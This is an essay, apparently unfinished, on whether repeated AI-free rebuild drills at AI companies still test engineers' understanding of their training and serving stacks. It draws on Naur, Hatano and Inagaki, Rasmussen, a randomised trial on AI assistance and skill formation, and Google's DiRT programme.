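# When Rebuild Drills Become Rehearsed Procedures: Repetition, Goodhart's Law and Tests of Human Understanding

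## What a rebuild drill is and what a pass is meant to show

A rebuild drill, also called a reconstitution drill, is an exercise in which a team of engineers reconstructs a working technical system from a stated starting point, within a time limit and without help from AI. The most likely users are companies that develop AI models. AI now writes much of the software these companies run on, and the engineers responsible for it may understand it less well than they once did. A team that can rebuild the system on its own presumably still understands it, and a pass is useful only if that presumption is correct.

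The exercise resembles disaster recovery, the older practice of restoring computer systems after an attack or a breakdown. ITPro's *What does disaster recovery look like in an AI-centric world?* gives the two figures that planners use. The recovery time objective is the target time for restoring a service, and the recovery point objective is the amount of data loss an organisation can tolerate. Both describe the service, while a rebuild drill, though also timed, tests people. A team could meet its recovery time objective by starting an automatic restore, and nobody would learn what the team knows.

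### The two stacks and the runbook

In engineering, a "stack" is the layers of software and machinery that together do a job. A company that develops AI models has two stacks that matter here.

The training stack is the software and infrastructure that the company uses to train a model, which means adjusting the model's internal numbers over a very large body of data until its outputs improve. Data pipelines collect and clean the data and feed it in. The computation is far too large for one machine, so other software splits it across many machines and keeps them synchronized. At intervals the system saves a checkpoint, a copy of the partly trained model from which the run can restart after a crash, and monitoring software checks for problems. These parts depend on one another in ways that a list does not show. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes one case in *When AI builds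 itself*. A routine upgrade began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave the problem to Claude, which changed one setting at a time until it had isolated the cause, a single obscure debugging flag. This took about two hours, when it would normally take two to three days.

The serving stack runs the trained model and answers users' requests. In *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, a conference talk about his work on Claude's reliability at Anthropic, Alex Palcuie follows a request through the stack. The request first reaches the edge servers, then the front ends, which decide whether to admit it and check the user's quota. It then goes to the inference back ends, where specialised chips produce the answer one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. The back ends also keep a key–value cache, which stores intermediate results so that the model doesn't have to process the whole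 text again for each new token.

That cache is fragile, and when the machines lose it, they must suddenly reprocess many prompts. On Palcuie's graphs, the number of requests roughly doubles at the moment errors appear. Claude, shown such a graph, concludes that demand has risen and recommends more servers, when the useful response is to find out what happened to the cache. Palcuie has corrected it six or seven times, and he expects a newcomer to the team would be swayed by the same wrong answer.

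A runbook is a written sequence of steps for carrying out a known operation or recovering from a known failure. A runbook for a lost cache might list which graphs to check, which traffic to hold back and in what order to restart the machines. Well-run teams keep many runbooks, so that a tired engineer in the middle of the night can act correctly without working everything out afresh. But a runbook can only cover failures that somebody has already met or foreseen.

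Consider an invented team, eight engineers at an AI company. Every six months they must rebuild a ten-component training and serving stack from an empty cluster, a group of networked machines with none of the company's software on them. They have five days and no AI tools. Five of the components belong to training:

- the data pipeline
- the scheduler that hands jobs to machines
- the distributed training code
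- the checkpoint store
- the training monitor

The other five belong to serving:

- the edge servers
- the front end
- the inference back ends
- the key–value cache
- the service monitor

The engineers may use public software libraries and their own notes, but not the company's existing code. They pass if, by the end of the fifth day, they have trained a small test model, moved it to the serving side and got acceptable answers from it to a fixed list of requests.

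### Why people want such drills now

Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. The figure counts lines that went into production and can be attributed to Claude by Anthropic. Anthropic later put the share at over 90% of code contributions in September 2026 in the prospectus for its stock-market listing, according to Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026). The two figures don't establish a trend, because the prospectus doesn't define "contribution" and its number comes from internal records that no outsider has verified. Google put AI's share of its new code at 75% in April 2026, subject to engineers' approval, up from 50% the previous autumn. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) relays that figure and adds that nobody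 has measured the share for the whole industry.

None of this proves that anybody understands less. An engineer who reads every line carefully may know a program well without having typed it, and many of Anthropic's staff judge Claude's code to be about as good as human code, including in how easily the next engineer can understand it. The volume of code is a stronger reason for doubt. By Anthropic's count, its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Human review has become a bottleneck there, and an automated Claude reviewer now reads proposed changes as well. People are unlikely to absorb eight times as much code as thoroughly as before.

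Some engineers say they have lost touch with their code. One Anthropic employee, quoted by the company, describes days when "everything breaks and I don't understand why". In TechRadar's *'Skills you stop exercising are going to go away'*, Addy Osmani, another engineer there, describes how a person reads one AI answer well, skims the next and ends up unable to explain a line of code when asked. In Maestro's *AI Fails Like We Do* (2026), Sylvain Kalache says the oldest response to a breakdown is to find the person who wrote the faulty code and sit down with them. The records will still list an author, but he says that with an AI assistant, "you actually may not know what you wrote".

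Engineers used to learn a system by fixing its breakdowns, and AI is moving into that work too. Google's *AI in SRE* describes developing autonomous agents for complex on-call duties, the shifts in which an engineer stands ready to respond to failures. As automation takes the routine cases, people will likely be left with the unusual and difficult ones and have less practice to prepare them, an effect InfoQ (2026) calls the Leftover Principle. Palcuie learned Claude's serving stack by being on call for it alone for three months. He asks what an engineer learns if Claude finds the fault and proposes the fix, and the engineer merely approves it. He leaves the question open, but he is firm that Claude cannot yet run incident response by itself, and his team is still hiring.

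The worry is older than AI coding tools. In a talk that InfoQ transcribed, a speaker reads out a classic warning that automated systems depend on the skills of people who once did the work by hand, and that later operators cannot be expected to have those skills. Fewer of those later operators may now be entering the field. According to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*, junior technical hiring at Anthropic fell from 27% to 9%.

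These accounts are testimony and argument, and nobody in them measured understanding before and after. Ordinary work would not supply that measurement either. Rohde (2026) argues in *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* that AI output can mask a decline in the human ability to diagnose and recover, because managers mistake the output for the ability. The paper is a conceptual synthesis with no new data. But if the mechanism is real, a company could lose the ability to recover while every figure it tracks improves, and it would find out only when something failed or when it deliberately took the AI away.

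The drill takes the AI away because engineers will sometimes have to work without it, even though they will normally have it. Palcuie's job, for example, includes repairing Claude while Claude is down. Engineers in that position could switch to a competitor's model, but ITPro reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had overlapping disruptions of two to three hours in early September 2026. The overlap shows that a model and its fallback can fail at the same time, though it is weak evidence that engineers need to rebuild without AI, since they could usually wait out an outage that short. A company might also have working AI that it no longer trusts. Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus that models which help to build their successors could pass on flaws that would be "difficult to detect or remediate", as quoted in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Engineers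 who suspected such a flaw would have good reason to keep the model out of the repair.

Narrow news searches in late 2026 found no published rebuild drill from any frontier developer (a company that builds the most capable models). They found only reports of preparedness exercises. For example, *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout*, in Tom's Hardware, describes exercises in which OpenAI's teams "discuss and work through a range of potential scenarios".

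### From a pass to a conclusion about understanding

Understanding a system here means being able to explain why it is designed as it is, predict how it will behave, diagnose unfamiliar faults and change it safely. Similarly, *Understanding* (Bloomfield, 2026) follows the philosopher Catherine Elgin in distinguishing people who can use an account to reason, explain and act from those who can merely recite it. Bloomfield wants engineers to assess understanding openly instead of taking it for granted. One obstacle is the illusion of explanatory depth, in which people believe they understand a complex system in detail until someone asks them to explain it step by step. Because of that illusion, a company cannot establish whether its engineers still understand the stack by asking them, and has to give them a task that tests it.

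What a referee sees at the end of a rebuild drill, however, is a working system. Getting from there to a claim about what the engineers understand takes four premises:

1. The team rebuilt the system.
2. It did so unaided.
3. The task was a fair sample of what a real loss would demand.
4. Success on that task requires understanding.

If all four hold, a pass is good evidence that the team understands the system. If any one fails, the team may still understand it, but the pass is only weak evidence of that.

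The first premise can mostly be checked by looking, though an AI service can be running and still give wrong answers. Johnny Yu, an analyst whom ITPro interviewed, says that the same input does not always produce the same output, and he advises organisations to check after a recovery that the outputs fall within expectations. The invented team's rules therefore require acceptable answers to a list of requests, not just green lights on a monitor.

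The second premise, that the team works without AI help, needs checking. AI help can come through a code editor or a search engine, or through material prepared earlier. If an engineer had Claude write the notes in March, the team that follows them in June is using AI help even with every tool switched off. It also matters who counts as the team. If two of the eight engineers carry out the whole rebuild while the other six do as they are told, a pass is little evidence of what the six understand, and no evidence that the company could rebuild the system after those two resign.

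The third premise goes beyond what a referee can observe. A company cares about the whole range of losses that might occur, which test designers call the domain, and the drill is one sample from it. The drill starts from an empty cluster, but a real loss might leave half the components running, damage the checkpoints without anyone noticing, or happen in the week after a major change to the data pipeline. A team could be good at rebuilding from an empty cluster and poor at most of the other cases.

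The fourth premise is false whenever someone can succeed without understanding, and a sufficiently complete runbook makes that possible. If the notes list every command in order, a careful person who had never seen a training stack might complete much of the rebuild by typing them in. Distinguishing that person from someone who could have written the notes requires tests that separate understanding from recall.

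Repetition threatens the last two premises but has little effect on the first two. A referee can check that the system works and that the AI tools were off as reliably in the sixth round as in the first. The third and fourth premises depend on how the task relates to the team's preparation, which changes once the team has done the task. Suppose the eight engineers write down what went wrong in the first round and practise the slow parts before the second. The empty-cluster rebuild is now the one part of the domain they have prepared for, so their performance on it is a poor guide to the rest. Their notes also contain much of the solution. None of this is cheating, and some of the preparation may well have deepened their understanding, but the pass alone doesn't show by how much.

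An example with invented numbers illustrates the size of the loss. Suppose an observer thinks it equally likely that the team does or does not understand its stack. In the first round, a team that understands would pass 90% of the time and a team that does not would pass 10% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, a pass raises the observer's confidence that the team understands from 50% to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1), or 90%. If the runbook then improves until a team without understanding passes 60% of the time, and the other rate stays the same, a pass raises an observer's confidence from 50% to only 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6), or 60%. The loss comes from the higher pass rate of teams that do not understand, which a company cannot observe directly if it records only its own team's passes.

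## Knowing the steps and understanding the system

In the early 1980s, writers on programming, expertise and industrial control rooms each tried to explain what separates people who understand a procedure from people who can only follow it, and their answers are similar enough to combine.

### What a program's documents leave out

Peter Naur (1985), in *Programming as Theory Building*, argued that the main product of programming is a theory in the programmers' heads, and that the program text and its documentation are secondary. Naur, a computer scientist at Copenhagen University, took this sense of "theory" from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. People who have a theory of an activity can do it well, and they can also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it. For a program, Naur holds that this knowledge goes beyond the documents in three areas:

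- how each part of the program corresponds to the activity in the world that it handles
- why each part is the way it is
- how best to change the program when someone needs it to do something new

An engineer with a theory of the serving stack could explain, for instance, why the front end checks a user's quota before the request reaches the back ends, and where a new limit on very long requests should go.

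Naur's evidence is a few cases that he knew first-hand or had heard about from people involved. In one, a group he calls A had written a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a machine can run. Group B had to extend it to handle a slightly larger language on a different computer. Group B had the annotated code, extensive written discussion of the design and personal advice from group A, which reviewed its proposals. In several major cases, group B proposed patches that would have ruined the compiler's structure, even though the design already included facilities for the job and the documentation discussed them at length. Members of group A saw the problem at once and suggested simple solutions. Other programmers later maintained the new compiler without group A's guidance. After about ten years, the original structure was still visible, but their additions had made it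 useless.

Anecdotes like this can't show how common the problem is. A better manual might have helped, but group B already had the relevant pages and didn't see that they applied. Naur also points out that programmers can usually make a change in many ways that work, but some fit the design and others damage it. A referee who checks only that the program runs would accept any of them.

### Routine experts and adaptive experts

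An engineer who can only follow the runbook may still follow it very well. *Two Courses of Expertise* (Hatano and Inagaki, 1984) calls such people routine experts. They work quickly, accurately and automatically, but they cannot adapt to new problems. Adaptive experts are also efficient, and they understand why the procedure works and what sort of thing they are applying it to. The paper counts people as performing a skill with understanding if they can explain why it works or, failing that, can either judge whether a variation on the usual method is appropriate or modify the method when the constraints change.

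Their example of routine expertise is an amateur gardener who has grown many African violets in a greenhouse that automatically controls temperature and humidity. As long as the greenhouse keeps working, the gardener can grow them without knowing which conditions the flowers like or what the fertiliser contains.

Routine practice can still help with other tasks. In one of Hatano's studies, third graders who took after-school abacus lessons became faster and more accurate at adding and subtracting on paper, and made fewer systematic mistakes, but they did not understand carrying and borrowing any better. Abacus and paper arithmetic share basic operations, such as adding single digits, which the practice improved. An engineer who has rebuilt a stack six times would probably be quicker at many related jobs for the same reason, so her speed at them would be weak evidence that she understands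 the stack.

Hatano and Inagaki tentatively suggest that repeated practice builds understanding under three conditions. First, the material varies naturally, as weather and plants do for a farmer. Second, little depends on the result, so people feel free to experiment. Third, the people around them value understanding more than prompt performance. A rebuild drill can easily meet none of these conditions if the team starts from the same empty cluster every time, with a deadline and managers waiting for the result. The psychologists had some experimental support for the second condition. They asked college students to translate an English letter into Japanese and told some of them to expect an evaluation. Those students spent longer and looked up more words, but they did less with the expressions whose meaning they had to infer. They seem to have been careful with individual words but neglected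 the letter as a whole.

### When the rules run out

Jens Rasmussen came to the same distinction from engineering. He worked at a Danish atomic energy laboratory, where he designed a reactor control room and studied how technicians debug electronic circuits, according to Surfing Complexity's blog post *From Rasmussen to Moylan* (2026). His 1983 paper *Skills, Rules, and Knowledge* separates three levels of behaviour.

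Skill-based behaviour is smooth and automatic, like riding a bicycle, and people generally can't describe how they do it. In rule-based behaviour, a person recognises a familiar situation and applies a stored rule, which they can describe. The rule may come from experience, a colleague or written instructions. Knowledge-based behaviour begins when no rule fits. The person then has to work out the goal, reason about the system with a mental model, and test possible plans by trying them or predicting their effects.

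The same instrument reading can serve any of these levels. Rasmussen's example is a flow meter. An operator who treats the reading as a sign applies the rule that if the valve is closed and the needle is in the wrong place, the meter needs recalibrating. If the needle is still wrong afterwards, the rule can't help any further. An operator who treats the reading as a symbol asks what in the pipes could produce it, and may suspect a leak. Rasmussen argues that people cannot use signs to generate new rules or to predict how a system will respond to an unfamiliar disturbance. Similarly, someone who reads the doubled request count on Palcuie's graphs as a sign of demand adds servers. Suspecting a lost cache requires a model of the serving stack.

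Rasmussen quotes testimony to the US Congress from operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which had a serious accident in 1979. One operator said he had interpreted a gauge using the emergency procedure, which covered only accidents the designers had anticipated. Another said the operators were "still trying to determine which procedure to go by", but nobody had written a procedure for their situation.

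Competent people move between the levels all the time. An engineer who understands the stack will do most of a rebuild by following rules, because that is quicker, so her use of a runbook is no evidence that she lacks understanding. An observer learns more from what she does when the runbook no longer helps.

On these accounts, people know the steps if they can get from the expected starting point to the expected result. They understand the system if they can also work out what will happen, and what to do about it, when the starting point, the system or the goal has changed. The accounts differ mainly over explanation, which Naur requires, while Hatano and Inagaki also accept someone who adapts the method correctly but can't put the principle into words.

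### A theory never built and a theory out of date

A team can lack understanding of a system because it never had any, or because the system has since changed. Ginac (2026), in *Epistemological Debt*, applies Naur's idea to AI-generated code. He uses the term for the share of a system's behaviour that no maintainer can currently explain, and describes two ways it grows.

He calls one of them non-construction. An engineer who is new to a system pastes an error message into a language model, accepts the patch and does the same with the next error, perhaps dozens of times. She never builds a theory of the failing code. This can happen to senior engineers too, since a programmer with twenty years' experience who joined the project last month has no theory of the code either.

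The other is divergence, in which an engineer has a sound theory of a system that no longer exists. Ginac imagines an engineer who designed the retry logic of a payment service three years ago. Over six months, AI-generated changes rework that logic, and she reviews and approves every one. Customers then start seeing duplicate charges. Relying on her old theory, she goes quickly and confidently to the check she designed to catch duplicates, but it is working perfectly. One of the changes had moved the point at which the system creates a payment's identifying key, so each retry now arrives with a new key and counts as a new payment.

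Ginac proposes separate tests for non-construction and divergence. To detect non-construction, an assessor measures the engineer's comprehension separately from task completion, then sees whether she can cope with an unfamiliar part of the system. To detect divergence, the assessor takes away the AI and asks the same engineer to diagnose faults in code she worked out herself and in code that changed without her. The change history shows which code is which. If she diagnoses only the faults in code she worked out herself, her theory of the system is probably out of date.

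She might also have a current theory but not be paying attention, so Ginac adds a step in which the assessor tells her to verify her work. If her performance recovers, she had only been inattentive, and if it doesn't, she has no current theory to apply.

That step is uncertain because a good engineer with an outdated theory, told to verify, may read the changed code and update her theory on the spot. She would then recover for a reason unrelated to attention. A short time limit would reduce this problem but not remove it. The comparison between old and new code also assumes that the faults are equally hard, which someone would have to establish, perhaps by trying them on engineers who know both. Ginac presents all this as a proposal, and nobody has run the study he sketches. He says that the existing evidence supports non-construction better than divergence, which nobody has measured directly.

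Naur recommended something like a rebuild when nobody with the theory of a program remains. He thought a new team should usually discard the program text and solve the problem afresh, because nobody can recover the theory from documents alone. A first rebuild without AI might therefore give a team the theory it lacked, but it would be a theory of the stack the team had just built, which could be quite different from the one in production. The payment engineer could rebuild her retry logic from memory, pass the drill, and still look in the wrong place for the duplicate charges. A drill that starts from an empty cluster can reveal non-construction but will rarely reveal divergence.

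### A trial in which finished code and comprehension came apart

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested something close to non-construction in a randomised trial. Tamkin works at Anthropic, and Shen did the research on a fellowship there. They recruited 52 programmers through a crowd-work platform. All used the programming language Python at least weekly, and none had used Trio, a package of Python code for running several tasks at once. Anthropic describes the participants as mostly junior, though more than half reported at least seven years of coding experience.

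Participants had up to 35 minutes for two tasks, writing a timer that prints each passing second while other functions run and writing a function that retrieves records and handles missing ones. All had instructions and web search. Half, chosen at random, also had an AI assistant that could produce the complete correct code on request. Everyone then took a 14-question quiz worth 27 points, without AI. It covered seven concepts from the tasks, and participants had to debug code, read code and explain ideas.

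The AI group took about 23 minutes on average and the other group about 25, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = 0.391). All 26 people with AI finished the second task, while four of the 26 without it ran out of time. The AI group scored lower on the quiz, averaging 50% against 67% for the group that coded by hand, according to Anthropic's summary. The paper gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17. The gap is substantial on either figure, at about three-quarters of a standard deviation, and chance alone would rarely produce one as large (p = 0.010).

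The widest gap was on the debugging questions. Shen and Tamkin suggest that people without AI learned to debug by making mistakes and fixing them. The median participant in that group hit three errors, compared with one in the AI group, and more of the errors came from misunderstanding Trio. The explanation is plausible, but the breakdown by question type was exploratory and not preregistered.

In the AI group, participants who asked only conceptual questions, or asked for explanations along with the code, averaged between 65% and 86% on the quiz, while those who relied on the assistant to write or fix the code averaged between 24% and 39%. Each of these patterns included between two and seven people, who chose their own way of working, so the results can't show that asking for explanations causes better learning. Participants who retyped the AI's code by hand did no better on the quiz than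 those who pasted it. If that holds more widely, an engineer who types in commands from a runbook will not learn much from the typing.

The trial lasted about an hour and covered one library, and the quiz came immediately afterwards. No participant's job depended on learning Trio, and none rebuilt anything as large as a training stack. Results from other trials vary. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a supervised experiment by Contractor and Reyes, with 211 participants, in which access to an assistant raised later unaided scores by about a quarter of a standard deviation. It also describes trials by Liu and colleagues, with a total of 1,222 participants, in which assistance harmed later unaided performance, mostly among people who had asked for solutions instead of hints. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), a study with logic puzzles,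 people with cheap access to AI improved less than people with none (by 1.32 against 1.95 on the study's reward measure), though the statistical evidence for that gap is weak.

So we can't conclude that AI help always reduces learning. The argument about rebuild drills rests on a weaker claim, that people can complete a technical task and still understand it much less well than others who completed it. Shen and Tamkin's result supports that claim for beginners. We don't know whether the gap is as large among engineers who have worked on a system for years.

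### Four hard cases

A team that follows a perfect runbook but cannot explain it has no theory of the stack by Naur's standard, and Hatano and Inagaki would call its members routine experts at best. The team is still valuable to the company because it can recover from the one loss that the runbook covers. For any other loss, it would need the runbook's author, who may have left or may have been an AI model.

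A team that can explain everything but misses the deadline presents the opposite problem. Shen and Tamkin saw this on a small scale in a pilot study with 20 people. Only 60% of those working without AI finished both tasks in time, compared with 90% of those with it, but the group without AI scored much higher on the quiz. Screen recordings showed several of them struggling with ordinary Python syntax that had nothing to do with Trio, so the researchers added syntax hints to the main study. A rebuild team could likewise lose two of its five days to a forgotten configuration format. Missing the deadline would show that the team was slow, which matters in a real outage, but would be little evidence of whether it understood the system. But Ryle's notion of a theory includes being able to do the thing, so a team whose fluent explanations never lead to a correct diagnosis or a working change doesn't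 have one.

In some teams, only one member understands the system. Naur says that a program is alive while a team with its theory controls it, and dies when that team dissolves, even if the program goes on running and producing useful results. On that view, the system would die if that member left. Ginac's measure, epistemological debt, doesn't capture this risk, because he defines it as the share of behaviour that no maintainer can explain. If one engineer can explain all of it, the debt is zero. To detect the risk, a company would need to count how many people can explain each part. If the answer is often one, documents are unlikely to solve the problem, because Naur thinks newcomers acquire a theory by working closely with people who already have it. It makes sense for such a team to run the drill without the expert.

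The hardest case is the expert who has automated what she once understood. When asked why she restarts the scheduler before the checkpoint store, she says she just does. Rasmussen would expect this of skill-based behaviour, and the National Research Council's *In the Mind's Eye* (1991) warns that experts may be unable to describe the reasoning behind tasks they can perform. An interviewer could easily mistake her for someone who had memorised the runbook. Hatano and Inagaki's weaker criteria can help distinguish the two. If she can tell which changes to the order would be harmless, or adjusts correctly when the checkpoint store is half intact, she still understands the system but can no longer explain it. If she can do neither, she may have lost the understanding too. Ginac leaves open whether a theory decays like this when its owner applies it less often. Answering that would require testing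 the same people repeatedly over time.

### Is understanding just a large stock of procedures?

A sceptic could accept all of this and still deny that there are two kinds of knowledge. When the situation changes, a person who knows a thousand procedures fails less often than a person who knows one. Perhaps the engineer who "understands" just knows more procedures, including some general ones for finding faults, and someone following a big enough runbook could do everything she can.

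Naur offers two replies. The first, from Ryle, is that people can follow a rule well or badly, so if acting intelligently always meant following rules, they would need further rules for following the first ones, and so on without end. The second is that using a theory depends on seeing that a new situation resembles an old one. Naur thinks such resemblances, like those between faces or tunes, cannot be reduced to criteria.

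Both replies work better against runbooks than against the sceptic's general claim that understanding consists entirely of procedures, which may well be true. The regress arises only if people have to consult every rule, and the sceptic can say that the engineer's procedures are built into her brain and run without being consulted. Computers now recognise faces, which suggests that a mechanical process can detect a resemblance even when nobody can write down the criteria.

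But the sceptic needs more than that to defend the runbook. Suppose that each of the invented team's ten components can be working, missing or corrupted. That gives 3 to the power of 10, or 59,049, possible states, and all but one have something wrong. Nobody can write or memorise a procedure for each. An engineer who copes with a handful of these states chosen at random must be working out her procedures as she needs them, from something much smaller, such as a model of how the components depend on one another. Even if that model is itself a set of procedures, it lets her deal with states that nobody has prepared her for, which a stored list doesn't.

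The sceptic's best answer is that wiping everything and rebuilding from an empty cluster covers nearly all the states. The team has practised this procedure, and it would often work. But it would destroy a model that took months to train if the surviving checkpoints held the only copy. It would also fail if it reinstalled the original fault, such as a bad setting in the data pipeline. The runbook could warn about each of these cases once somebody had thought of it. Until then, the team has to know the stack well enough to see when the standard procedure is the wrong one.

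## How repeated recovery drills turn into rehearsed procedures

The invented team of eight engineers runs its rebuild drill five times over two years. The rebuild takes 9 days in the first round, then 6, 4, 2.5 and 2. The limit is five days, so the team fails the first two rounds, but the company lets the engineers finish so it can record their time. The improvement could mean that the engineers now understand their stack far better, as a manager would probably conclude, or that they have mostly memorised the exercise.

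### Where the seven days went

The first round is slow because nobody has ever started the whole stack from nothing. The worst surprise is a circular dependency. The scheduler waits for the training monitor to report that the machines are healthy, but the monitor is a job the scheduler has to start. The engineers copied this flaw from the production design, where nobody had noticed it because the two parts had never been off at the same time.

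Before round two, they remove the dependency from both the drill design and the production stack, which saves a day. They also write down the startup order and settings for the ten components, which saves two more days.

Before round three, the team turns most of those notes into scripts, short programs that carry out the steps automatically. The rules ban the company's existing code but allow the team's own notes, and the referee agrees to count the scripts as notes. The scripts install and connect seven of the ten components and save two days.

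The two remaining slow jobs are cleaning the data for the small test model and compiling public software libraries for the cluster's chips. In the week before round four, the team does both and leaves the results on a storage system that the drill cluster can reach. The cluster is still empty when the clock starts, so nobody has broken a rule, and the rebuild takes a day and a half less.

The engineers swap parts between rounds until round five, when everyone keeps the part they had in round four. This saves half a day of reading and handing over.

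| Round | Days | What the team changed beforehand | Days saved | Would the saving carry over to a different loss? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | Nothing | – | – |
| 2 | 6 | Removed the circular dependency | 1 | Yes, if both parts are down |
| | | Wrote down the starting order and settings | 2 | In part |
| 3 | 4 | Turned the notes into scripts | 2 | Only for components that are missing entirely |
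| 4 | 2.5 | Prepared data and libraries in advance | 1.5 | No, unless the company keeps such files ready for production |
| 5 | 2 | Kept people on the same parts | 0.5 | Only if the same people are available |

Removing the circular dependency improved the system itself and would help anyone who had to carry out the recovery. Preparing the data and libraries helped only because the team knew the task and the date. Keeping people on the same parts made each of them quicker at one job but left them knowing less about the other nine components.

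The notes and scripts are harder to classify. They would be valuable if the company ever lost a whole cluster. Somebody had to understand the starting order to write it down, but an engineer who runs a script a year later doesn't need to. The scripts are also written for empty machines, so one that creates a fresh checkpoint store could overwrite checkpoints that had survived a real loss.

### Why the time alone cannot separate learning from memory

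Part of every rebuild is waiting for machines. Suppose training the small test model and copying it to the serving side takes a day and a half each round. The team's own work then fell from 7.5 days to half a day. This could be because the system became easier to start, the engineers got better at working out how any broken stack behaves, or they already had the answers to this particular loss. The company records only the total time, so its records don't show how much of the seven-day saving came from each.

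A second team could record the same five times while spending the months between rounds simplifying how the components start and practising diagnosis. Both teams might then face a cluster in which half the components still run and the checkpoint store is corrupted, a loss that would have taken either of them nine days to repair at the outset. The second team might now need three days, and the first might need eight if the only saving that carries over is the day it gained by removing the circular dependency. The company could not have predicted this difference from the drill times, which were the same for both teams.

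The time can even improve while understanding declines. If the two engineers who wrote most of the scripts had resigned after round three, their replacements could have run the same scripts in rounds four and five and finished just as quickly. By round five, the time is also nearly useless for comparing teams. The machines alone need a day and a half, so every team would finish in about two days, however well it understood the stack.

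Recovery times from real failures have a different weakness. In a podcast that Google (2026) recorded at SREcon, a conference for engineers who keep online services running, the engineer Clint Byrum said that incident durations are too unrelated for a change in their average to mean much. He based this on simulations by Stepan Davidovic. A repeated drill avoids most of that noise by keeping the task constant, but a constant task is also the easiest kind to memorise.

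Private DevOps, a consultancy that sells recovery drills, recommends repeating the same scenario so that the numbers are comparable. It also recommends a more informative measure than time, a log of every pause, question, guess and step missing from the runbook. One person keeps the log while another, who did not write the runbook, carries out the recovery. The consultancy takes a shorter log in the next round as evidence that the fixes worked. That is reasonable if the operator is new each time, since she cannot have memorised the last round. If the same person operates twice, the log could shrink because the runbook improved or because she remembers what to do.

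The log mainly measures the runbook, because Private DevOps does not count a recovery as a pass if any step was missing from the runbook. An operator could therefore pass without working anything out, which makes the drill useless as a test of understanding, though ideal for testing documents.

### How a runbook goes stale

The production stack keeps changing between rounds. Suppose that after round three the company moves its checkpoints to a new format, and the old restore method stops working. The drill requires only a small trained model and acceptable answers, so the team's scripts can keep building the old kind of checkpoint store. The team passes rounds four and five with a procedure that would fail on the real stack. If the company had required the drill to match current production, the scripts would have broken and round four might have taken five days, a result less welcome to the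 manager but more useful.

Simon (2025), in *Running Disaster Recovery Plan Tabletop Exercises*, describes how this happened at the University of Michigan, where a team of 13 staff and two managers looked after more than 70 computing services. The recovery plan for web hosting had three owners in succession, and the third never worked alongside the first. A server upgrade deleted the scheduled tasks that moved old site archives to long-term storage, and nobody noticed until the older backups had expired.

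The Michigan team had tested each plan at least once a year, but most owners did this by thinking through the recovery alone. Someone who imagines following their own plan is likely to fill its gaps from memory without noticing them. In 2024 the team worked through three attacks together, with colleagues playing managers and other departments. In discussion, they identified shared dependencies, such as networking and authentication, that some owners had considered "too obvious to list".

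Private DevOps reports similar decay in nearly every drill. The runbook lists a person who has left, the passwords needed for recovery have expired because nobody uses them, or the recovery environment no longer matches production. AI-written code could speed this up. In a talk summary in USENIX's *SREcon26 Americas Conference Program* (2026), Michelle Brush of Google predicts that such code will make systems too complex to manage with traditional methods, including runbooks. The summary includes no measurements to support this. Still, runbooks have more chances to go out of date as each engineer merges more code.

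AI might also fix the problem it causes, because a model that reads every code change could update the runbook the same day, which few human teams manage. This would be a clear gain for a company that only wants to recover from a known loss.

But it would make the drill a worse test of the engineers. The invented team probably learned most when it had to work out why the scheduler wouldn't start. If a model finds the answer and writes it down, the engineers only have to type another command, and Shen and Tamkin's participants did no better after retyping AI code than after pasting it. Private DevOps keeps the runbook's author away from the keyboard because the document tends to leave out things only the author knows. An operator who gets stuck can at least ask that colleague afterwards. If a model wrote the runbook, perhaps nobody on the team has the missing knowledge, and the model is switched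 off under the drill's rules.

Mistakes may also be harder to catch. If a runbook included Claude's misreading of Palcuie's graphs, an engineer with no mental model of the stack would have little reason to question the instruction to add servers.

### How Google chooses and runs its tests

Google's large recovery-testing programme changes the task from one event to the next. Its site reliability engineers founded DiRT (Disaster Recovery Testing) in 2006, starting with role-playing exercises, according to O'Reilly's *Google DiRT*. Google's own account, *Weathering the Unexpected*, describes an annual event that lasts several days. Staff deliberately break live systems, and the organisers stop leaders, experts and other critical people from taking part. Under this rule, the invented team's round five would have failed because it relied on having every specialist in place.

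Teams at Google write tests for their own services. At first Google asked only that every major user-facing team write some tests and that they be safe. It accepted that some were not very useful, but tolerated fewer weak tests as the programme grew. A central technical team designs the major tests and reviews all the others for quality and impact, while coordinators handle the schedule. Routine failures, such as a single service switching to its backup, belong in continuous testing during the rest of the year. The annual event concentrates on complicated failures and on the less-tested connections between teams.

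Engineers from several areas must review each test, which also needs a plan for undoing it, and a command centre watches all the tests as they run. If the owners of a service already know that it would not survive a test, they can declare in advance that it has failed and keep it running. Nobody can declare a pass in advance, so the invented team would still have to take the next test after three passes in a row.

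Google's simulated disasters grew larger as staff fixed the faults that earlier ones had exposed. One test took down the main servers that hold the company's source code. A later one simulated an earthquake near headquarters by shutting down a data centre. Some teams responded by moving their services onto their office workstations. These moves all failed because the testers had also disconnected the headquarters campus. The outage also disrupted the authentication systems, locking most teams out of their workstations. Notes from the source-code outage would have been of little help with these problems.

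The earthquake scenario included an emergency conference call. In the first drill, only one person found the plan and joined the right call. In the next, more than 100 people did, and Google discovered that the line could hold only 40. This was progress, since staff now knew where the plan was, and the second drill exposed a fault that the first could not have. But those 100 people might not have found any other emergency document. In another test, staff at a data centre had to buy large amounts of diesel without their usual approvers. They didn't know where to find the written process for emergency spending, and one employee offered to put the six-digit bill on his own credit card.

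Google runs DiRT to find and fix faults, so it has little need to know how much of an improvement came from better systems and how much from staff remembering the last drill. The company's account also includes no pass rates or comparison of how well its staff handled real failures before and after the drills. The drawbacks are clearer, since each event occupies hundreds of people for several days, and the tests have caused accidental outages and sometimes lost revenue.

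### Tested plans and real disasters

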